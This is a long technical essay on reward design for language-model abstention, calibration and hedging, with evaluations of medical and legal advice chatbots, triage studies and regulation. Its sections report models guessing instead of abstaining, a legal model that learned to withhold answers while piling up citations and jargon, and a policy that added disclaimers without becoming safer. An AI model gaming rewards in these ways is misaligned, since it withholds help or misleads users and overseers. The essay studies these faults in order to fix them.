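Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and **abstention**, declining to give an answer, earns 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, it earns on average $p - (1-p)c$. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

When the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one ($c=1$), answering is better than declining if confidence is above 0.5. The threshold is 0.75 for $c=3$ and 0.9 for $c=9$. If there is no penalty for mistakes, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than declining.

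Most tests of language models grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

GRPO training creates the same incentive. Suppose the policy declines in three of four attempts and guesses in the fourth. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each abstention gets −0.58. If it is wrong, all four attempts get a reward of 0 and the policy doesn't change. Training can therefore make guessing more likely relative to abstaining, but never less likely.

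Models probably most need to abstain on questions about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if, say, 20% of patternless facts such as birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained to predict text should make up at least 20% of such facts. The terms of a town's rent ordinance may be facts of this kind.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on four leading models in a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered a factual question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, so a developer who compared models by accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved the score at every error penalty they tried. Without the remedy, all four models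 scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't penalize refusals. The test also measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. The November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

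| Model | Month | Guesses when it lacks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so the later figure of 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models have become worse again.

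A low guessing rate doesn't guarantee few errors, because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't get right. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest makes about 6 errors in 100 questions, while one that knows 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest makes about 7. The test also covers a broad range of topics, so a developer of a medical or legal assistant would need to measure guessing separately in that field.

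### Three values instead of two

The simplest fix is to use the threshold formula as a reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and trained with GRPO. Under this rule, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group of attempts. In a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +0.30. In a group with three right answers and one abstention, it is −1.73. The other attempts give a rough estimate of whether the policy can answer the question correctly.

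The researchers compared this with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to wrong answers and abstentions alike. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

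The three-valued reward halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. On a harder set of questions, it reduced right answers from 26.1% under the two-valued reward to 15.0%, and wrong answers from 73.7% to 15.9%.

Wei and colleagues also tried imitation, sampling 256 answers to each training question and teaching the model to say "I don't know" when all of them were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, answering from memory, then got an average of 9.8% of questions right and 11.3% wrong across four tests. With the three-valued reward, it got nearly twice as many right (18.6%) and only slightly more wrong (12.9%).

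On CRAG, the trained Llama model was right in about 74% of the answers it gave. At that accuracy, answering is worthwhile if a mistake loses 1 point, but if a mistake loses 9, the model would average −1.18 points per question and should have declined them all. A developer could train with a larger penalty, but no single penalty would suit both a question about a library's opening hours and one about a drug dose.

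### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Developers can avoid fixing the penalty in advance by training the policy to state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

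If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. For $p=0.6$, honestly stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the policy also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other scoring rules lack this second property. Suppose the developer replaces the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, then earns $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.19$ on average. An answer the policy knows to be false, stated with zero confidence, earns 0, so the policy would do better by giving the false answer.

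Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with supporting paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answers, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
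|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the model's stated confidence became accurate, and it gave almost as many right answers as before. On other subjects, its stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Answers given with 90% confidence might be right only 70% of the time there, so a developer who relied on a 90% threshold would accept many wrong answers.

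GRPO also limits what such training can teach. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the policy learns only from the confidence values it states. If it writes "95%" in every attempt, GRPO has no lower number to reinforce. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by using the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

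When advice has no answer key, a judge would have to supply $z$. The policy would then learn to predict whether the judge will approve, so its "90% sure" would reflect the judge's mistakes.

### A legal model that stopped answering

A reward can also produce too few answers. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no legal questions without rewarding correctness at all. The reward was

$$r = z_{\text{citations}} + 0.7\,z_{\text{jargon}} + 0.3\,z_{\text{length}},$$

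where each $z$ measures how far a reply exceeds the untrained model's average, in standard deviations, up to a maximum of 3. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 new questions, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
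| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 types of task, entirely because of missing answers. The trained model answered 10.9% of the questions and got 65.7% of those right, so its overall accuracy was 7.2%. The higher accuracy among the questions it answered means little, because there were only about 35 of them. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right.

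Sahoo and Shenk prove that, under such rewards, a policy that never answers earns at least as much as any policy with the same average citations, jargon and length. They assume that the model can write equally long, learned-looking text with or without an answer. The policy that never answers earns strictly more than one that sometimes gives a short reply, such as a bare "Answer: Yes". If replies with and without an answer differ only in the final line, the policy that answers and the one that never does earn the same. The result therefore shows that the reward does nothing to prevent evasion, but not that training will produce it.

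The experiment also leaves the cause open. The policy may have learned to avoid commitment, or the 256-token limit on replies may have cut off the answer, which came last. Average reply length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, and the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to separate the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk have not yet done so.

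They propose several repairs:

- **Reward correctness.** A bare correct answer scores about −1.1 and the late-training replies about 1.0, so the weight on correctness would have to exceed roughly 2.
- **Penalize a missing answer.** They estimate that a penalty of 0.5 would be enough.
- **Change the format.** The answer should come first, and the reward for length should stop below the token limit.
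- **Verify citations.** Only those found in a case-law database should count.

The first repair may be weaker than it looks. Their correctness score gives +1, 0 or −1, like TruthRL's reward. A model that is right 55.6% of the time gains 0.11 on average by answering, or 0.22 if correctness has a weight of 2, while increasing citations by one standard deviation adds 1. The penalty for missing answers works better on an exam where every question has an answer, but in real advice it would bring back guessing.

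### When declining does harm

All these rewards give an abstention at most 0, on the assumption that a user who gets no answer is no worse off. That fails for the parent of a five-week-old with a fever, who may wait until morning, and for a tenant whose deadline is tomorrow. If abstaining is worth $a$ instead of 0, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{c+a}{1+c}.$$

With $c=9$, the threshold is 0.9 when not answering scores 0 ($a=0$) and 0.5 when it scores −4 ($a=-4$). If not answering does as much harm as a wrong answer, the policy should always give its best answer.

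Some mistakes are also more harmful than others. Suppose a policy loses 1 point for an unnecessary trip to hospital and 99 for a missed serious infection. It should then send the baby to hospital whenever the chance of serious infection exceeds 1%. A policy that puts that chance at 5% gives a 95% probability that the baby can stay at home. That clears the 0.9 threshold for answering, but advising the family to stay at home would be a mistake. For urgent advice, a developer has to weigh the consequences of each action as well as the probability that a statement is true.

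Kalai and colleagues (2025) call penalties based on real harm impractical because they depend on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a threshold in each question. But for a medical assistant, physicians could at least set rough penalties for wrong advice about common complaints, such as fever in a young baby, and the developer could then see which advice those penalties favour.

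### Scoring hedges, questions and referrals

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every reply. A reply can also give an answer with a warning, ask for a missing fact or send the user elsewhere, and each calls for its own score:

| Response to the tenant | What should raise the reward | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining: "I can't tell whether this clause is valid" | The policy's answers to such questions are usually wrong | It could have answered, or the delay is costly |
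| Hedging: "The clause is probably void" | The stated doubt matches how often such answers are right | The same warning appears in every reply |
| Asking: "Which state do you live in?" | The answer could change the advice | The user has already said so, or urgent advice has to wait |
| Referring: "Take the notice to legal aid today" | The case needs a professional whom the tenant can reach in time | The referral is unnecessary, too late or too vague to follow |

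The Brier score can penalize hedging every answer equally. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. If the policy attaches 70% confidence to every answer, its confidence is accurate on average, but its Brier score, the mean squared error, is 0.21. Attaching 95% to the first half and 45% to the second lowers the score to about 0.15. A developer could score verbal hedges the same way by assigning a probability to phrases such as "probably" or "almost certainly".

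Asking a question should carry a small penalty as well as a reward, since Ding and colleagues' policy learned to ask too many. When some possible answers would make the case urgent, a reply can combine the question with conditional advice: "If your baby is under three months old, go to hospital now. How old is he?"

An agent can refer people too readily or not clearly enough. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned to add more disclaimers without being rated safer, while the summed reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* led to a fever reply in which the advice to seek care was hard to find. Both studies graded text, so they didn't measure how many parents would make a needless trip or stay at home too long. Physicians often disagree about emergency referrals, so one physician's opinion is a poor standard for rewarding them.

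A developer can test for both faults with pairs of questions that differ in one fact. In one version the baby is five weeks old, and in the other he is eleven months old, drinking and alert. If a policy earns the referral reward only when it handles both versions correctly, it gains nothing by sending every child to hospital or by keeping every child at home. The developer could also write the tenant's question with and without an eviction notice.

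## How the advice performs in use and who is responsible for it

Rewards, rubrics and judges grade the text of a reply, but the parent of the feverish baby also has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide whether to leave for hospital. A reply that scores well can still fail to help if any of these steps goes wrong. There is now good evidence that leading models write strong medical answers, but less evidence that people make better decisions with their help.

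### Models compared with physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional tests how well models answer clinicians' questions about consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, and physicians wrote a rubric for each. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Author of the answers | Score |
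|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

About a third of the cases come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the selection includes the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as their natural share. A score of 59.0 therefore doesn't mean that the product handles 59% of ordinary questions well. Choosing cases that models find hard probably lowers the models' scores more than the physicians', which makes the physicians' result more striking. However, a rubric gives credit for each point that an answer includes, and a physician writing for a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the official score includes a correction for length, which should remove some of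 the advantage of longer answers.

OpenAI built the test, the winning product and the model that grades the answers. The choice of grader can change the scores considerably. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that one version of a competing system scored 58.5 with GPT-5 as the grader and 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which sells that system. This 7.5-point difference is about half the gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians. A more generous grader would probably raise the physicians' score too, so the gap might remain with a different grader, but scores from different graders are not comparable.

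The testing software also affects the score. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question, but according to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, the standard software sends the model only the last message. Sending the whole conversation raised their system's score by 5.0 points with one grader and 6.3 with the other.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported a comparison of physicians with several AI models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, which free ChatGPT users receive. The physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel then compared their answers with the models', reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on qualities such as accuracy, communication and completeness. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary context.

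Padding an answer raises a checklist score more easily than a panel's rating, although OpenAI again ran the comparison. The larger limitation is that both sides responded to an already written conversation, whereas doctors do much of their work earlier, by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

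### When members of the public ask for help

The best-known test of whether people benefit from a model's medical knowledge is a randomised trial from Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios to imagine happening at home. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

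The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios without a participant:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care, and most people in each group chose wrongly.

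Most of the loss in identifying conditions came from poor communication in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. When a model named the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

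The models also made mistakes. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. For the level of care, model error was the larger problem. Working alone with complete information, the models chose wrongly in 43.7% of cases on average, so better communication could not have brought participants close to full accuracy.

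These models date from 2024, so the trial no longer shows how good the available advice is, but its findings about testing are less dated. Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between the participants' results and the models' scores on matching medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated participants scored higher than the human ones, with less variation, and their results only weakly predicted the human results. This is a serious problem for developers who train a policy on simulated patients and then use them to measure its progress.

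### Trials with patients

More recent trials involve people with actual medical concerns. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. It asks about the patient's situation, explains what to expect and builds a list of questions for the doctor. A control chatbot used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only minimal instructions. They analyzed 866 conversations with 802 American adults between November 2025 and May 2026.

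| Share of positive ratings | Minimal instructions | Structured preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: preparation was comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: content fitted the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Patients: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients: knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients: were satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |

The two chatbots used the same model and differed only in their instructions, so the way a conversation proceeds can matter a good deal. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either chatbot is better than preparing with pen and paper. Patients also abandoned about 42% of the conversations, and the clinicians rated only the completed ones.

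Clinicians' and patients' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. The study was designed to detect at least a moderate correlation, so a weak one may exist. Even so, a developer who used patient satisfaction as a reward would have little assurance that clinical quality was rising with it.

Google has also tested a chatbot that takes medical histories before a clinic visit. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance. They corrected or added to as many as six conversations. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

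### Recognizing an emergency

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each version.

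ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%). The 64 replies came from four cases, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one, ChatGPT Health identified a blood result that suggested the man's breathing was beginning to fail, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The 52% error rate therefore reflects a weakness with emergencies that are still developing, and mostly with one asthma attack.

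Details that should not affect the recommended urgency sometimes changed it. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% otherwise, though most of the changed recommendations were still acceptable. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when he gave only his symptoms, but in none when he added normal laboratory results. Developers could look for such failures with the same kind of paired questions that they use to test referrals.

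Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the test's format had caused part of the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required a single letter from A to D and allowed no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access ChatGPT Health, so they gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

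| Format | Acceptable level of care, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| A patient's wording, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| A patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The free-text replies appear to perform worst, but every one rated as not urgent enough had recommended same-day care. Judges had to put that advice in the 24-to-48-hour category because the scale had nothing between that and "now". In 60% of free-text replies, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient should check or report. For example, a reply might tell a parent, "if he is under three months old, go now". Such conditional advice cannot be scored properly on a test that provides one message and accepts only one of four letters as an answer.

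The effect was reversed in a separate experiment with another asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the lettered option for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies. A single percentage from either format is therefore a poor measure of safety. The format does not explain everything, though, since a same-day appointment may be too late for someone whose inhaler has stopped working.

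Tests of newer models still find differences between them. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 replies about high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of care 89.11% of the time. Half of its 50 cases were emergencies, a far higher share than a chatbot would normally receive. The models were less accurate on less urgent cases, so in ordinary use they could send many people to hospital unnecessarily.

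In July, after Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested the product, OpenAI also began letting American users connect their medical records, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). More data may not help in every case. In the February study, adding laboratory results and other measurements raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. But the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low went from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

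### What a professional reviewer catches

Many developers expect a doctor or lawyer to catch the remaining mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, an AI system that used the open model Llama 4 Scout. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

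The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Seeing CORA's answer led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. The danger lay in wrong advice that looked well sourced:

| CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it | At least one seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, physician at first wrong | Physician adopted it in 17 of 50 cases (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
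| Wrong, physician at first right | Physician resisted it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly choose which wrong answers would look well supported, so those questions may have been harder. Still, model judges also accept citations to related sources too readily, so training against such a judge could leave human reviewers with more of the mistakes they are worst at catching.

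The physicians had already committed to an answer, so they could compare it with CORA's. A doctor who only approves a finished draft may be more likely to accept its errors. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides first, and a tool called AI Consult then checks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study that Penda carried out with OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with it. They judged the visits from the records, so they could have missed a wrong treatment if the patient forgot to mention a symptom.

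Penda had tried earlier versions of the tool and found that it had to intervene at the right moments without tiring clinicians with alerts. If nine of ten warnings are trivial, a busy clinician may dismiss the tenth too. The threshold for a warning therefore matters as much as the checker's accuracy.

### Finding errors after release

Professionals usually do not review AI advice before it reaches consumers, and there is too much of it for them to do so. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in 10,000 received harmful advice, that would be more than 23,000 people a week.

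OpenAI therefore uses software to look for possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health replies. It reported in June that the share of replies with at least one flagged issue had fallen by 71% in two months. If the share had started at 1%, for example, it would have fallen to 0.29%, or 2.9 million flagged replies per billion. The figure also excludes problems the software can't detect, including omissions such as missing advice to seek care.

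Expert review of a sample can measure what such software misses, provided the sample includes replies that the software did not flag. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 replies. Experts review 200 of the flagged replies and find that 120 are harmful, and they review 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find five. The estimated total is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{120}{200} + 99{,}000 \times \frac{5}{1{,}000} = 600 + 495 = 1{,}095,$$

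so the software catches only about 55% of the harmful replies. A team that reviewed only flagged replies would never learn about the other 495. That number is itself uncertain, because it depends on five cases. The true number could plausibly lie anywhere between about 160 and 1,150. Reviewing more replies about infants, chest pain or court deadlines would narrow the range where errors cost most.

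Even an expert cannot tell from a transcript whether the parent went to hospital. Developers can find out by following up with users, but few people respond. In Google's trial of appointment preparation, Tan and colleagues received two-week follow-up surveys for only 95 of the 866 conversations. T-Tech could see within 48 hours whether a customer had come back to its support agent. The developer of a medical assistant would have to persuade users to report back or connect to their records.

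### Legal advice inside and outside court

Mistakes in court filings are easier to find, because an opponent and a judge have reason to check them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false, which a text search would have exposed.

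The public list of AI errors in court matters that Demir cites cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that had no errors or whose errors went unnoticed. But its more than 2,000 entries show that professional review often fails, even when the reviewer risks a fine and the check takes minutes.

Controlled tests of legal research systems, such as the Vals comparison with lawyers, measure accuracy better, but they use prepared questions. A tenant without a lawyer has to know that an eviction notice matters before mentioning it, and then recognize the one urgent step in the reply. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had trouble with the medical equivalents of both tasks.

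Their design would transfer easily to housing law. Researchers could give people a lease and a set of letters, let some of them use an AI system, and record whether they find the deadline and choose a sensible next step. A control group with web search or a legal aid website would show whether the system helps people more than those sources do. The number of correct statements in the system's replies would be a secondary result.

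A tenant's mistake may also leave no public record. If the tenant withholds rent on bad advice and moves out before a hearing, no judge reads the advice. Court records therefore mostly show errors in filed documents and contain little about advice that leads people to file nothing.

### Duties and the records they call for

A professional who uses an AI system usually remains responsible for the work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A firm can sensibly decide how much to verify only if the developer discloses how often the tool fails on that kind of task, so an average failure rate across all legal work is of limited use.

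In the United States, the regulation of medical software depends heavily on who receives its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that showing the basis is not enough to make a review independent, so developers would be wise to test clinicians with wrong but plausibly sourced advice and keep the results. Software that advises patients cannot use the exemption, and whether it counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do.

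The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with many AI-based medical devices and AI that helps judges research or apply the law. A chatbot that explains a lease to a tenant would normally fall outside these groups. Providers of high-risk systems must document the design, training data and tests, build in automatic logging, and design the systems for human oversight. The people overseeing them must be able to recognize the risk of relying too much on AI output. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

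Other rules restrict how companies present their AI systems. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI developers from using terms or designs that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Training can create this problem by accident, because the policy may begin to write as if it were a doctor if the judge gives higher scores to replies that sound like a doctor's. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed like a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

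Courts may also have to decide when advice becomes unlicensed practice. In March 2026 an American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's help to a woman trying to reopen a disability case she had settled. The insurer alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. Such a case could depend on whether the system gave general information or told one person what to do, and the rewards described in earlier sections favour advice that fits the person's situation.

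Each of these duties makes different records useful:

| Duty or dispute | Useful records |
|---|---|
| A lawyer's duty to verify | Tool version, sources opened, who checked each citation, error rates for the task |
| US exemption for decision support | Intended users, the basis shown for each recommendation, tests with wrong advice |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Training data, rubrics and reward formula, judge versions, test results, logs |
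| Ban on posing as a professional | Tests for claims to be a doctor, criteria that reward a professional tone |
| Advertising claims | Comparisons with professionals on the tasks that the company advertises |
| Claims of unlicensed practice | The full conversation, the system's instructions, criteria for personal advice |

If a parent reads a long reply, misses the sentence about going to hospital, and the baby becomes seriously ill, a record of the final model alone would not be enough to find the cause. An investigator would also need the conversation, the model version, the rubric's weights, the judge's known errors and any test in which urgent advice had become harder to find. These records could also show that the developer knew about the fault before release, which gives developers a reason not to keep them unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.
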